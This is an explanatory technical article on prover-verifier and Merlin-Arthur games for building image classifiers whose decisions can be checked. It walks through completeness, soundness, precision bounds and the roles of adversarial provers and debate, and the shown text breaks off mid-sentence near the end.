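# Prover-verifier games for verifiable image classifiers: what they guarantee and why pixels are hard

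## What does it mean to verify a classifier's decision with a game?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, such as a boat, an island or a handwritten 4. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the network labels example pictures correctly, but a person can't read the resulting decision rule from those numbers. A prover-verifier game is a way to build a classifier whose decisions come with something to check. One program, the prover, sees the whole picture and selects a small part of it. Another program, the verifier, sees only that part and has to name the class. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, credit Anil and colleagues (2021) with the general idea.

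A heat map is the more common way to find out what a network's decision relied on. A separate computation, run after the decision, colours each pixel by how much it seems to have mattered. Suppose a network has learned to recognise horses by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of many horse pictures. A good heat map would highlight the tag, but an actual one might not, because nothing forces the colours to match what the decision relied on. Zuse Institute Berlin's *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, the project page of a group that builds such games, states that highlighting methods rest on heuristics alone.

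A developer can also manipulate the map that explains a decision. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) collects several demonstrations. Some explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, probe the network with altered inputs that never occur in real data. A network can behave normally on real inputs and arbitrarily on the altered ones, which lets the developer choose what the explanation shows without changing how real inputs are classified. Explanation methods can also perform poorly without any manipulation. *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* (Turan) cites a chest X-ray benchmark by Saporta and colleagues (2022) in which every method tested lacked accuracy and reliability.

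### Proofs from a prover nobody trusts

The game's structure comes from the theory of computation. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) studied how a verifier with limited computing time can check a claim by a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The two can exchange messages, and the verifier can toss coins.

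*Randomized Verification*, from the University of Waterloo, gives a standard example about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. The prover claims that two graphs differ, meaning that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. For large graphs the verifier cannot try every renaming, so it picks one of the two graphs by a secret coin toss, shuffles the names of its dots, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same graph under different names, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess. The chance that a false claim passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

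Two properties make this a proof. *Completeness* means that when the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with overwhelming probability. *Soundness* means that when the claim is false, no prover, whatever its strategy, can get the verifier to accept it except with a tiny probability. Umans's *Interactive Proofs* summarizes these properties as "true assertions have proofs" and "false assertions have no proofs". The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it only needs to trust that its own coin tosses are random.

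László Babai independently developed a similar scheme, with Merlin as the prover and Arthur as the verifier. In a Merlin-Arthur proof, Merlin sends a single certificate and Arthur tests it. *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)* describes this as a degenerate type of interactive proof because there is no real back-and-forth. The image classifier has the same one-message form.

### The same idea with pictures

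In the version by Wäldchen and colleagues, the claim is "this picture shows a boat" and the certificate is a part of the picture. Their Merlin-Arthur classifier has three players, all of which can be neural networks. Merlin, the helpful prover, selects a part of the picture to lead Arthur to the correct class, while Morgana, a hostile prover, selects a part to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur receives a part without being told which prover chose it, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

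A *feature* is the selected part of the picture. A greyscale picture is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, and a feature is a set of pixel positions together with the values at those positions, such as "pixel 210 has brightness 0.9 and pixel 211 has brightness 0.8". Another picture contains the same feature only if it has the same values in the same positions, so a sail shifted one pixel to the left counts as a different feature. The *mask* is the set of positions without the values, and the mask size is the number of positions. Arthur receives the original values for pixels inside the mask and either a fixed baseline value or random noise for the rest.

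*Abstention* is there because Morgana can always select a patch of nothing in particular. No honest classifier could tell a boat from an island by a few pixels of blank sky, and a forced choice would make Arthur wrong about half the time through no fault in the rule it had learned. So "don't know" is an acceptable answer to Morgana. To Merlin it is a failure, since Merlin's job was to find something that settles the matter. This gives the two definitions:

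- *Completeness* is how often Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's selection.
- *Soundness* is how often Arthur avoids a wrong class on Morgana's selection, by being right or by abstaining.

Soundness guarantees less for a classifier than for an interactive proof. In an interactive proof, it holds for each false claim against every possible prover. The only randomness comes from the verifier's coin tosses, so repetition can make the error as small as one likes. For a classifier on a large problem, soundness can only be measured as a rate against one particular Morgana, and the randomness comes from which image is drawn. Arthur always gives the same answer for the same feature, so repeating the check cannot correct a wrong answer. Babai and Moran (1988) hoped to capture proof by "overwhelming statistical evidence". The classifier also has statistical evidence, but it concerns a collection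 of images rather than the individual image being classified.

### One hundred pictures

This example uses 100 test pictures, 50 of boats and 50 of islands. The two provers each select part of every picture, so Arthur answers 200 times. The counts below, for three different Arthurs, are invented.

| Verifier | Answers to Merlin (right / wrong / don't know) | Completeness | Answers to Morgana (right / wrong / don't know) | Soundness |
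|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably trained | 90 / 4 / 6 | 90% | 15 / 8 / 77 | 92% |
| Always abstains | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100% |
| Uses a private code | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0% |

A verifier that always abstains is perfectly sound, since no prover can make it give a wrong answer, but it is useless because it never classifies anything. A report of "100% soundness" is therefore uninformative without the completeness.

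Completeness alone is not enough either. If Merlin and Arthur train together, they can learn a code in which a background pixel from the top left corner means "boat" and one from the bottom right means "island". Merlin sees the whole image and sends the pixel that stands for the correct class, so Arthur answers correctly every time, although neither pixel has anything to do with boats or islands. Morgana can then make Arthur answer wrongly every time by sending the pixel from the other corner, which reduces soundness to zero.

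Totals can also hide poor performance on one class. Suppose the 90 correct answers in the top row consist of 48 boats and 42 islands. Wäldchen and colleagues base their guarantee on the worse of the two classes, so completeness is 42 out of 50, or 84%. If 6 of Morgana's 8 successes are on islands, soundness likewise drops from 92% to 88%. Turan and colleagues pool all classes in their main definitions, so the two papers' percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

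### How much a feature tells about the class

Completeness and soundness describe Arthur's behaviour, but a user of the classifier would like to know whether the feature itself indicates a boat in pictures generally, not just in those where Merlin chose to present it. Information theory provides units for measuring this.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a share p of some pictures belongs to one class and the rest to the other, the entropy is

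H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With 50 boats and 50 islands, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. If all the pictures show boats, it is 0.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 pictures contain a certain feature, loosely a sail, and that 36 of those 40 are boats. The *precision* of a feature is the share of pictures containing it that have the same class as the picture it was taken from. A sail taken from a picture of a boat therefore has a precision of 36/40 = 0.9. If we know that a picture contains the sail, the remaining uncertainty about its class is H(0.9), about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. The *mutual information* between the feature and the class is the reduction in uncertainty, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

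A patch of sea that occurs in 30 boat pictures and 30 island pictures has a precision of 0.5 and carries 0 bits of information about the class, while a feature that occurs only in boat pictures has a precision of 1 and carries 1 bit.

A feature can be informative about the class and still have low precision. If Merlin takes the sail from one of the 4 island pictures that contain it, the sail's precision for that picture is 4/40 = 0.1, because most pictures with a sail are not islands. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits, since the sail is as informative as before but points to the wrong class.

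Merlin selects a feature from every picture, so we are interested in the average over all of them. Wäldchen and colleagues show that the entropy of the class minus H(average precision) is a lower bound on the average mutual information. If half of Merlin's features have precision 1 and half have precision 0.8, the average precision is 0.9 and the lower bound is 0.53 bits, while the actual average is about 0.64. They prefer to state their results as precision because entropy rises steeply near certainty. Even a precision of 0.99 lowers the bound by 0.08 bits.

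Textbook mutual information averages over pictures with and without the feature, whereas the 2024 definition considers only the pictures that contain it. The two can differ greatly for rare features. A feature that occurs in just 2 of the 100 pictures, both of them boats, has a full bit of mutual information under the 2024 definition and about 0.02 bits under the textbook one. Turan and colleagues describe containment as a binary variable, which reads like the textbook version, but the floor in the previous paragraph needs the 2024 definition. Under the textbook one, it would fail for any Merlin that relied on rare features of perfect precision.

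With realistic pictures, we can almost never count examples as we did with the sail. A feature large enough to indicate the class will most likely occur only once in the dataset, so there are no 40 pictures to compare. We could train a generative model to produce the missing pictures, but then we would have to trust that model. The game instead relies on counting Arthur's right and wrong answers, which is easy to do.

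### What "formally verifiable" covers

A theorem shows that completeness and soundness together put a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's features, and therefore on their mutual information with the class, under assumptions about the data and Morgana's strength. When researchers call such a classifier formally verifiable, they mean that it has this bound on how informative the selected features are. Training does not guarantee that the bound will be high. Wäldchen and colleagues describe their approach as "Use a heuristic and verify success afterwards!", much as one trains an ordinary network without any guarantee and then measures its accuracy on unseen images.

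In one proposed example, a company makes hiring decisions with a Merlin-Arthur classifier, and an outside auditor measures its soundness using their own Morgana. If this Morgana rarely fools Arthur, the auditor can inspect Merlin's features for sex, race or attributes closely correlated with them. The test is reliable only if the auditor's Morgana is about as capable as the company's Merlin.

None of this proves that a particular answer is correct, because the bound is on an average and the feature in any individual case can still be bad. The reasonably trained Arthur above gets 4 pictures wrong even with Merlin's help, and the sail appears in 4 pictures of islands.

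The game also does not prove that the classifier withstands small changes to the input. An adversarial example changes pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the network's answer. Morgana can hide pixels but cannot alter the visible ones, so soundness means robustness to hiding. For example, covering part of a boat should not make Arthur classify it as an island. An Arthur with excellent soundness might still fail when every pixel becomes a little brighter. Other methods can prove robustness to that kind of change.

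The bound is also not a causal guarantee, as Turan and colleagues say explicitly. If the source tag appears with horses in both the training and test pictures, it is a highly informative feature. Merlin may select it, and completeness, soundness and precision can all be excellent. Arthur would then be identifying horses from visible text, but a person who looked at the selected pixels would have a fair chance of noticing.

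## Why does the game need a hostile prover?

A simpler design has only two players, a selector and a classifier, and trains them together for accuracy. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built it for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their selector marks some of the words, and the classifier makes its prediction from those words alone. Training rewards correct predictions and short selections without needing people to mark the relevant words, which is expensive. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, used the design to produce such markings automatically.

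The classifier can get the answer right from ten words that don't contain the reason for it. Suppose that every picture of a boat or an island shows both sea and sky, so that neither is informative about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the players can still turn them into a private code, like the one with the corner pixels. If Merlin sends sea for boats and sky for islands, Arthur is always right, because he can infer the class from which patch Merlin chose.

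*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) described this failure in text classifiers and called it degeneration. For example, a selector could select a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The paper also measured something close to degeneration on beer reviews, in a model whose selector first predicts the label from the whole review and then uses that prediction to pick words. With a tenth of the words selected, this model classified 87.1% of the reviews correctly, while a classifier given the full text reached 87.6%. However, only 68% of the selected words lay in passages that people had marked as relevant. From a review that compared a beer to swamp water, the model selected a full stop, the word "looks" and the word "no" twice. The model of Lei and colleagues was less accurate, at 82%, but 86% of the words it selected lay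 in the marked passages.

One response is to keep two players but stop training them together. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training lets a selector encode the prediction in its explanation. They instead train a predictor to estimate the class from any subset of the input, regardless of who chose it. Such a predictor would give a patch of sea even odds of coming from a boat picture, because it has not learned how Merlin chooses patches. Their EVAL-X method uses the predictor to detect encoded predictions, and REAL-X uses it to train a selector. But we then have to trust the predictor's estimates for every possible subset. A hostile prover removes that need, though we have to trust her skill instead.

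### What Morgana changes

Morgana breaks the sea-and-sky code by sending the sky from boat pictures and the sea from island pictures. Arthur doesn't know who sent a patch, so he cannot use the code only with Merlin.

His way out is to abstain. Suppose that Merlin sends sky for every island and Morgana sends sky for every boat. Let q be the probability that Arthur answers "island" when he sees sky, and let him put the rest on "don't know". (Putting it on "boat" would only give Morgana a use for sky in island pictures.) Wäldchen and colleagues train Arthur on a weighted sum of two penalties, with a weight γ for Morgana's selections and 1 − γ for Merlin's. For the sky patch the sum is

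−(1 − γ) log q − γ log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 1 − γ. If γ is 0.75, Arthur answers "island" a quarter of the time and abstains otherwise. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 in their experiments, so abstention wins for any patch that Morgana can send as often as Merlin can.

Since abstention counts as a failure for Merlin, he needs a feature that lets Arthur safely commit to a class. A sail would work if sails occur only in boat pictures, because Morgana can only select what is in the picture, and an island picture contains no sail. Merlin therefore moves to features that occur in only one class.

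This only works if some feature of the permitted size separates the classes. Otherwise, Merlin has nothing to switch to and completeness falls. Anyone who measures completeness will notice this failure, which makes it much better than degeneration, where accuracy looks excellent but the explanation is worthless.

### Rival selectors in text

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) brought a hostile selector into text classification. Each class has its own three players. For the positive class, a helpful selector picks words from positive reviews, a rival picks words from negative reviews to make them look positive, and a discriminator tries to tell which kind of review each selection came from. Another three players do the same for the negative class, although in practice the players share networks.

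Chang and colleagues worked out the best strategies for a simplified version of the game. The rival should pick each word as often as the helpful selector does, as far as the rival's own reviews allow. In a made-up example, suppose commas occur in 90% of reviews of both kinds, while "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the helpful selector picks commas, the rival can match it, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. If the helpful selector picks "excellent" wherever it occurs, the rival can pick it in only 5% of negative reviews. With equal numbers of both kinds of review, 30 out of every 35 selections of "excellent" come from positive reviews.

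The helpful selector thus no longer gains from using punctuation as a code. It does best by choosing, from the words that are more common in its own class, the set that carries the most information about that class within its length limit.

The proof assumes that words occur independently of each other given the class, and that the selectors also pick each word independently. In real text, words depend on context. For example, "good" means something else after "not". Wäldchen and colleagues read the assumption as limiting the provers to one feature at a time, without context. They add that if features were independent, we could model the data directly and would have little need for the game. The theorem also applies to perfect players and gives no figure for imperfect ones. Chang and colleagues left a guarantee for more than two classes to future work.

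Their experiments dropped the independence assumption and used neural networks that read the whole review. They compared the selected words with human markings using the F1 score, which is high only if most selected words are marked and most marked words are selected. On Amazon book reviews, the game scored 43.6, against 29.5 for the cooperative design of Lei and colleagues, and on electronics reviews it scored 46.4 against 31.3. The game also did best on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. The exception was the aroma of beer, where it scored 40.1 and the cooperative design scored 57.3. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because the marked passages about aroma often mix praise and complaint. Each method's score is the best of several settings on the same marked reviews, so all the scores are probably a little too high.

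They also showed the selections to people and asked them to guess which aspect of the beer the words were about and whether the verdict was good or bad. For the appearance of beer, people got both right from the helpful selection 59% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. When they saw words chosen to support the opposite verdict, 41% of their answers named the right aspect but the wrong verdict. A hostile selector can evidently find material that misleads both people and networks.

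### One prover, and who moves first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) named these games. In its setup, a single prover always argues for the same answer, such as "this image contains a blue plus". The prover is therefore helpful when the claim is true and hostile when it is false. The verifier's only task is to answer correctly.

In their theory, Anil and colleagues consider which player should commit to a strategy first, and whether the players should already know the particular image when they commit. There are eight possible orders. For each, they look at the equilibria, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, and check whether the verifier accepts every true claim that comes with a good proof and rejects every false claim.

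| Order of play | What the equilibria look like |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before seeing the image (two orders) | The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound strategies |
| Both commit at once, then see the image | Complete and sound strategies are equilibria, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then both see the image | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
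| Verifier sees the image before committing (four orders) | The verifier simply adopts the rule "always give this image's correct answer" |

When the prover commits to its strategy first, it does better by sending uninformative messages than by revealing which claims are true. Suppose half the claims are true. If the messages reveal which ones, the verifier rejects every false claim with certainty, and the prover's penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability of a "yes", becomes infinite. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than say "yes" half the time, and the penalty is only 1 bit. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

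A verifier that commits to its rule first has to account for the prover's best reply. If the rule accepts some false claim, the prover will exploit that, and the verifier will be penalized for the error. If the rule accepts no false claims, the prover can do no better than send correct proofs of the true claims.

The argument assumes that a perfect rule exists. Wäldchen and colleagues object that for many classification problems, including their own, no strategy is perfectly complete and sound when feature size is limited. Training may also stop well short of equilibrium, and Anil and colleagues themselves warn that the system could then behave unexpectedly.

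In their experiments, they trained both players together because training for the verifier-first order takes a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by directly adjusting each message to be as convincing as possible. These attacks matter because a verifier can score well in training without checking the proof, by recognizing some habit of the prover's that gives away a false claim. A new attacker may not have the same habit.

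The simpler of the two tasks has no image. The prover receives one bit and sends one of 16 symbols to convince the verifier that the bit is 1. A verifier trained in the game withstood both attacks perfectly, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

The other task, FindThePlus, does use images, but they are only 10 × 10 pixels, in two colours. Each contains a single 3 × 3 plus, which is red or blue. The verifier looks at parts of the image through four movable windows, and the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, determines where they go. If the plus is blue, the prover directs the verifier to it. If it is red, the prover picks the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier should reject that patch.

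The game-trained verifier accepted all the true claims. Its specificity, the share of false claims it rejects, was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the directly adjusted messages, while the cooperatively trained verifier scored 0 against both. The results table labels these scores "precision", but the accompanying text also calls them specificity. They must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true claim is right in those cases, so its precision cannot be 0. In the Merlin-Arthur game, these scores measure soundness.

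They also come from the best of four training runs, measured at a favourable moment, and Anil and colleagues note that the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. I therefore read FindThePlus as evidence that the game can work on an image of a hundred pixels, but it provides little evidence about photographs.

Using one prover for both roles also has a practical drawback. If the prover argues for a class chosen at random from ten, it argues for the correct one only a tenth of the time. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore keep Merlin and Morgana separate, so that a user can always ask Merlin. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they use one Merlin, one Morgana and one Arthur for all classes. Arthur's network can then learn edges and corners once and reuse them for every class, and it can use the fact that each picture belongs to only one class.

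### Giving the rest to another classifier

Yu and colleagues' own remedy for degeneration keeps the selector and classifier and adds an opponent that receives everything the selector leaves out. The selector has to help the classifier while leaving the opponent as little useful information as possible. If the selector sends only a comma, the opponent gets all the informative words and easily classifies the review.

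The remedy helped. For the model that had picked full stops, the share of selected words in the marked passages rose from 68% to 86%, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. On a harder set of reviews, the new training reduced a classifier's accuracy from the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6%. This is still far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so quite a lot of evidence remained outside the selection.

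In this design, the selector has to collect all the evidence so that none is left for the opponent. If a boat has a sail and a hull, the selector should take both. Merlin, by contrast, can stop as soon as he has enough to convince Arthur.

Yu and colleagues prove that a short selection is optimal for their game if it suffices for the classification and leaves too little behind to classify from. But both classifiers can score well even when the selected features are uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with four film reviews in which the selector uses the word "The" as a secret sign for negation. The wording here is invented, but the trick comes from their paper.

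| Review | Verdict | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | Positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | film was not |
| The film was bad | Negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | film was not |

The classifier gets all four right by reversing the verdict whenever it sees "The". The opponent can only guess, since each leftover text occurs once with each verdict. So both classifiers behave as intended. Yet "The" and "good" each occur in both of the first two reviews, one positive and one negative, so they carry 0 bits of information about the verdict. The same is true of the other selections.

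Morgana would break this code by sending "good" from "The film was not good", which would lead Arthur to answer "positive". Similar choices would fool him on the other three reviews, so soundness would be zero.

Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that this is likely in practice. The selected words still overlap with informative ones, and the researchers think a more careful objective might fix the problem. Their other counterexample to this design involves features concentrated in a few images of one class and spread across many images of the other. The Merlin-Arthur game has the same difficulty.

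### Showing Arthur both features at once

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two opponents argue before one judge. For a classifier, this would mean that Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together and gives a single answer. This is less safe than showing him one prover's features at a time, even though he has more information, because seeing both lets Merlin and Arthur use a code without penalty.

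Wäldchen and colleagues' counterexample uses pairs of consecutive whole numbers, with the odd number written first. A pair belongs to class A if the even number is larger, as in [1, 2], [3, 4] and [5, 6], and to class B if the odd number is larger, as in [3, 2], [5, 4] and [7, 6]. A feature is one of the two numbers. Every number except the smallest and largest occurs in one A pair and one B pair, so on its own it carries 0 bits of information about the class.

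Merlin always sends the smaller number. Arthur considers all the pairs that fit what both provers sent, and picks the one with the largest sum.

| True pair | Class | Merlin sends | Pairs with that number | Arthur picks | If Morgana sends the other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 2] | B | 2 | [1, 2], [3, 2] | [3, 2], class B | Only [3, 2] fits |
| [3, 4] | A | 3 | [3, 2], [3, 4] | [3, 4], class A | Only [3, 4] fits |
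| [5, 4] | B | 4 | [3, 4], [5, 4] | [5, 4], class B | Only [5, 4] fits |

If Morgana sends nothing or repeats Merlin's number, Arthur picks the right pair by its sum. If she sends the other number, she completes the pair for him. Arthur is therefore always right, even though every feature Merlin sends him is uninformative.

The code fails if Arthur judges each feature separately, as he does in the Merlin-Arthur game. When the true pair is [3, 2], Morgana sends the 3. Arthur takes it for the smaller number, concludes that the pair is [3, 4] and wrongly answers A. The code worked in debate only because Arthur always saw Merlin's 2 as well, which ruled out [3, 4].

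Merlin and Arthur could still agree that 2 and 3 stand for A, that 5 and 6 stand for B, and that Arthur abstains on 1, 4 and 7. Among the six pairs from [1, 2] to [7, 6], this fails only for [3, 2], where both numbers stand for A, and [5, 6], where both stand for B. Completeness and soundness are then each two thirds, which is the best the players can achieve here, according to Wäldchen and colleagues. In debate, both would be perfect. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that debate would need extra restrictions on Arthur's strategy or on the data to support a guarantee like theirs. Even when Arthur judges features one at a time, the players are right on two thirds of the pairs using numbers that carry almost no information about the class, so a bound on information has to allow for data like these.

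## What exactly is guaranteed, and on which assumptions?

Wäldchen and colleagues prove two theorems about the precision of Merlin's features. One guarantees perfect precision but requires a perfect Morgana and covers only part of the data. The other allows imperfect players and covers all the data, but it contains two numbers that nobody can measure for realistic images.

### Why nobody can simply measure precision

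As a formula, the precision of the feature M(y) that Merlin selects from a picture y is

P[ c(x) = c(y) | M(y) ⊆ x ],

where x is a random picture, c(x) is its class, and M(y) ⊆ x means that x contains the feature. The difficulty is the condition after the bar, since realistic pictures almost never share a feature.

Wäldchen and colleagues describe two problems with keeping the feature and filling in the rest of the picture artificially. Random, independent pixel values can create objects that weren't in the original. For example, a cat-shaped patch from a black picture becomes a black cat once it is surrounded by noise. A generative model avoids this, but it may have learned the same biases as the classifier. If every ship in the data is on water, the model will add water around any ship. A classifier that only detects water then gets all the completed pictures right, which hides the fact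 that it ignores the ship.

We also can't check how good the generative model is. This would take many real samples for each of many features, more than even the largest datasets contain (Wäldchen 2023, *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*).

The game avoids the problem because an evaluator can measure completeness and soundness on ordinary test pictures, even if no two of them share a feature. The completeness error ε_c is 1 minus completeness, and the soundness error ε_s is 1 minus soundness, each taken from the class where that error is higher. In the example with 100 boats and islands, the reasonably trained Arthur has an ε_c of 0.16 and an ε_s of 0.12.

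### Perfect precision on most of the data

Suppose Merlin has a fixed strategy, Arthur responds to it as well as possible, and Morgana always finds a misleading feature if there is one. Let ε_M be the fraction of pictures on which Arthur fails with either prover. Then, by the min-max theorem (Theorem 2.7), we can remove at most a fraction ε_M of the pictures so that every feature Merlin selects from the rest has precision 1 among them.

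The proof starts by removing every picture on which Arthur fails. Arthur answers "boat" to the feature Merlin selects from any remaining boat picture, since otherwise he would have failed on that picture. If an island picture contained the same feature, Morgana could send it to Arthur and fool him, so that island picture would already have been removed.

A bound for the whole dataset would be more useful. The obvious candidate is Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_M, where Pr(M) is the average precision of Merlin's features, but Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with fish and fruit:

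| Class | Its seven pictures |
|---|---|
| A: one fish or many fruits | Six pictures with one fish each, and one picture with six fruits |
| B: one fruit or many fish | Six pictures with one fruit each, and one picture with six fish |

The six fish are all different, and so are the six fruits. Each fish appears once on its own in class A and once in the crowded picture in class B. Each fruit also appears once in each class.

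Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever he can, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works for all twelve pictures with a single item, where Morgana has nothing misleading to send. It fails only for the two crowded pictures, so ε_M is 2/14, or 1/7. Yet each fish and each fruit has a precision of 1/2 and carries 0 bits of information about the class. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, Arthur would fail on only 1% of the pictures, and the precision would still be 1/2.

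The theorem holds here because it lets us remove the two crowded pictures, after which fish occur only in class A and fruits only in class B. But a user can't tell whether a new picture is one of those the theorem leaves out. Arthur answers "B" when he sees any part of the crowded fruit picture, and nothing in his behaviour suggests that he is wrong.

The guarantee also assumes a perfect Morgana, which may require trying every possible feature. This is feasible for small tables of data. The UCI Census Income dataset, which Wäldchen and colleagues use as an example, describes each person by 14 attributes, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image, the number of ways to choose 50 pixels has about 80 digits, so trying them all is infeasible.

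### A bound for imperfect players

Theorem 2.11 removes both restrictions. It states that

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − κα⁻¹ε_s / (1 − ε_c + κα⁻¹B⁻¹ε_s).

| Symbol | Meaning | Can an evaluator measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(M) | Average precision of Merlin's features | Only for small features in simple data |
| ε_c | Completeness error in the worse class | Yes |
| ε_s | Soundness error in the worse class | Yes, for a particular Morgana |
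| B | Class imbalance: the frequency of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one | Yes |
| κ | Asymmetric feature correlation: how far features can be crowded into a few pictures of one class and spread over many of the other | Not for realistic pictures |
| α | Relative success rate: how well Morgana finds convincing features compared with Merlin | Not for realistic pictures |

This numerical example of the proof uses 1,000 boats and 1,000 islands, with ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.01, and assumes for now that Morgana is perfect.

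1. Collect all the features with which Merlin successfully convinces Arthur that a boat is a boat. At least 950 boat pictures contain one of these features.
2. At most 10 island pictures contain one. In any island picture that does, Morgana could send the feature and Arthur would answer "boat".
3. So at most 10 of the 960 pictures that contain any of these features are islands, which is about 1%. The collection as a whole is therefore very precise.
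4. Individual features can be less precise than the collection, as the fish were. By definition, κ limits how much less. For the collection, the ratio of islands to boats is at most 10 to 950. If κ is 10, the average ratio for single features is at most 100 to 950, so on average at most 100/1,050, or 9.5%, of the pictures containing a given feature are islands.
5. Merlin fails on up to 5% of boat pictures. The proof assumes the worst about these and gives their features a precision of 0. The average precision is then at least 1 − 0.095 − 0.05, or about 0.85.

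If Morgana is imperfect, she may miss some islands that contain a convincing feature, so there may be more of them than the 10 on which she fools Arthur. With α = 0.5 there could be 20, which is why the formula divides ε_s by α. The same argument applies with the two classes swapped, and the theorem averages over both.

The formula depends on κ and α only through their ratio, κ/α. The next table varies this ratio and keeps the invented error rates and equal classes. Its values are calculated from the formula, not measured by Wäldchen and colleagues.

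| κ/α | Precision is at least | Mutual information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | No useful bound |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | No useful bound |

The last column uses the lower bound on mutual information given earlier,

average mutual information ≥ H(class) − H_b(Pr(M)),

where H(class) is 1 bit here and H_b is the two-class entropy function. The bound holds because the curve of H_b bulges upwards, so the average uncertainty that Merlin's features leave about the class is never more than the uncertainty at their average precision.

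This step only works if the guaranteed precision is at least 0.5. A lower bound of 0.04 allows the true precision to be 0.5, where the features may be completely uninformative, so putting 0.04 into the formula would wrongly give about three quarters of a bit. With these error rates, the guarantee disappears once κ/α reaches about 78.

### What the average hides

Even when the average precision Pr(M) is high, some features can be very poor, but Lemma 2.6 limits how many. For any δ between 0 and 1, Merlin selects a feature with precision of at least 1 − δ for at least a fraction 1 − (1 − Pr(M))/δ of the pictures. With δ = 0.2, an average precision of 0.94 guarantees that at least 70% of pictures get a feature with precision of 0.8 or more, while an average of 0.85 guarantees this for only 25%.

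Unequal classes weaken the guarantee further. Suppose 90% of the pictures are boats, so that B is 9. At κ/α = 10, the precision bound drops only slightly, from 0.855 to 0.846, but a feature that is uninformative about the class now has an average precision of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The entropy of the class is only 0.47 bits, and the information bound falls below zero. Even at κ/α = 1, the information bound is only 0.14 bits.

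This matters for classifiers with many classes. The theorem covers two classes, and Turan and colleagues extend it by comparing each class with all the others together. With ten equally common classes, each comparison has an imbalance of 9. Like the original, their version assumes that each input has exactly one correct class. Real data can violate this assumption. In the census data, 0.6% of the data points have an exact duplicate with a different income.

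The error rates themselves come from a finite test set. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − η, the true error rates exceed the measured ones by no more than

√( ln(4/η) / 2N ),

if the test data come from the right distribution. They define N as the size of the test set, but the rates are for separate classes, so N should be the number of test pictures in a class. With 10,000 pictures per class and η = 0.05, the margin is about 0.015. That is more than the whole soundness error of 0.01 in the example. Adding it to both error rates lowers the precision bound at κ/α = 10 from 0.85 to 0.73, and the information bound from 0.40 to 0.15 bits. Fortunately, this inequality is crude for rare errors. A standard binomial confidence interval would add only two or three thousandths to the soundness error.

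A larger test set doesn't help if it is biased. In the PASCAL VOC photographs, water is a strong sign of a boat, but in the world there is plenty of water without boats. To account for such bias, Wäldchen and colleagues reduce the guaranteed precision by the difference between the feature's precision in the data and in the world. If Merlin selects water, then either water really is informative or the dataset misrepresents it. The lemma doesn't determine which, but a person who sees the selected patch of water knows to check whether water is as strong a sign of boats outside the dataset.

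### How crowded can features be?

κ allows for datasets like the fish and fruit. Take a set F of features, such as the six fish, and consider only the pictures that contain at least one of them. For a single fish z, the definition compares two shares:

κ_l(z, F) = (share of these pictures in the other class that contain z) / (share of these pictures in class l that contain z).

In class B, only the crowded picture contains any fish, and it contains all of them, so the share for any given fish is 1. In class A, six pictures contain a fish, and each fish is in one of them, so the share is 1/6, and the ratio of the first share to the second is 6. To get κ for the dataset, we average this ratio over the pictures of class l that contain a feature from F, using the feature with the highest ratio in each picture. We then take the largest average over both classes and all possible sets F. For the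 fish and fruit, κ is 6.

The example also shows that the theorem leaves little room for improvement. With n fish and n fruits, both error rates are 1/(n + 1), κ is n, and α and B are 1. The formula then gives

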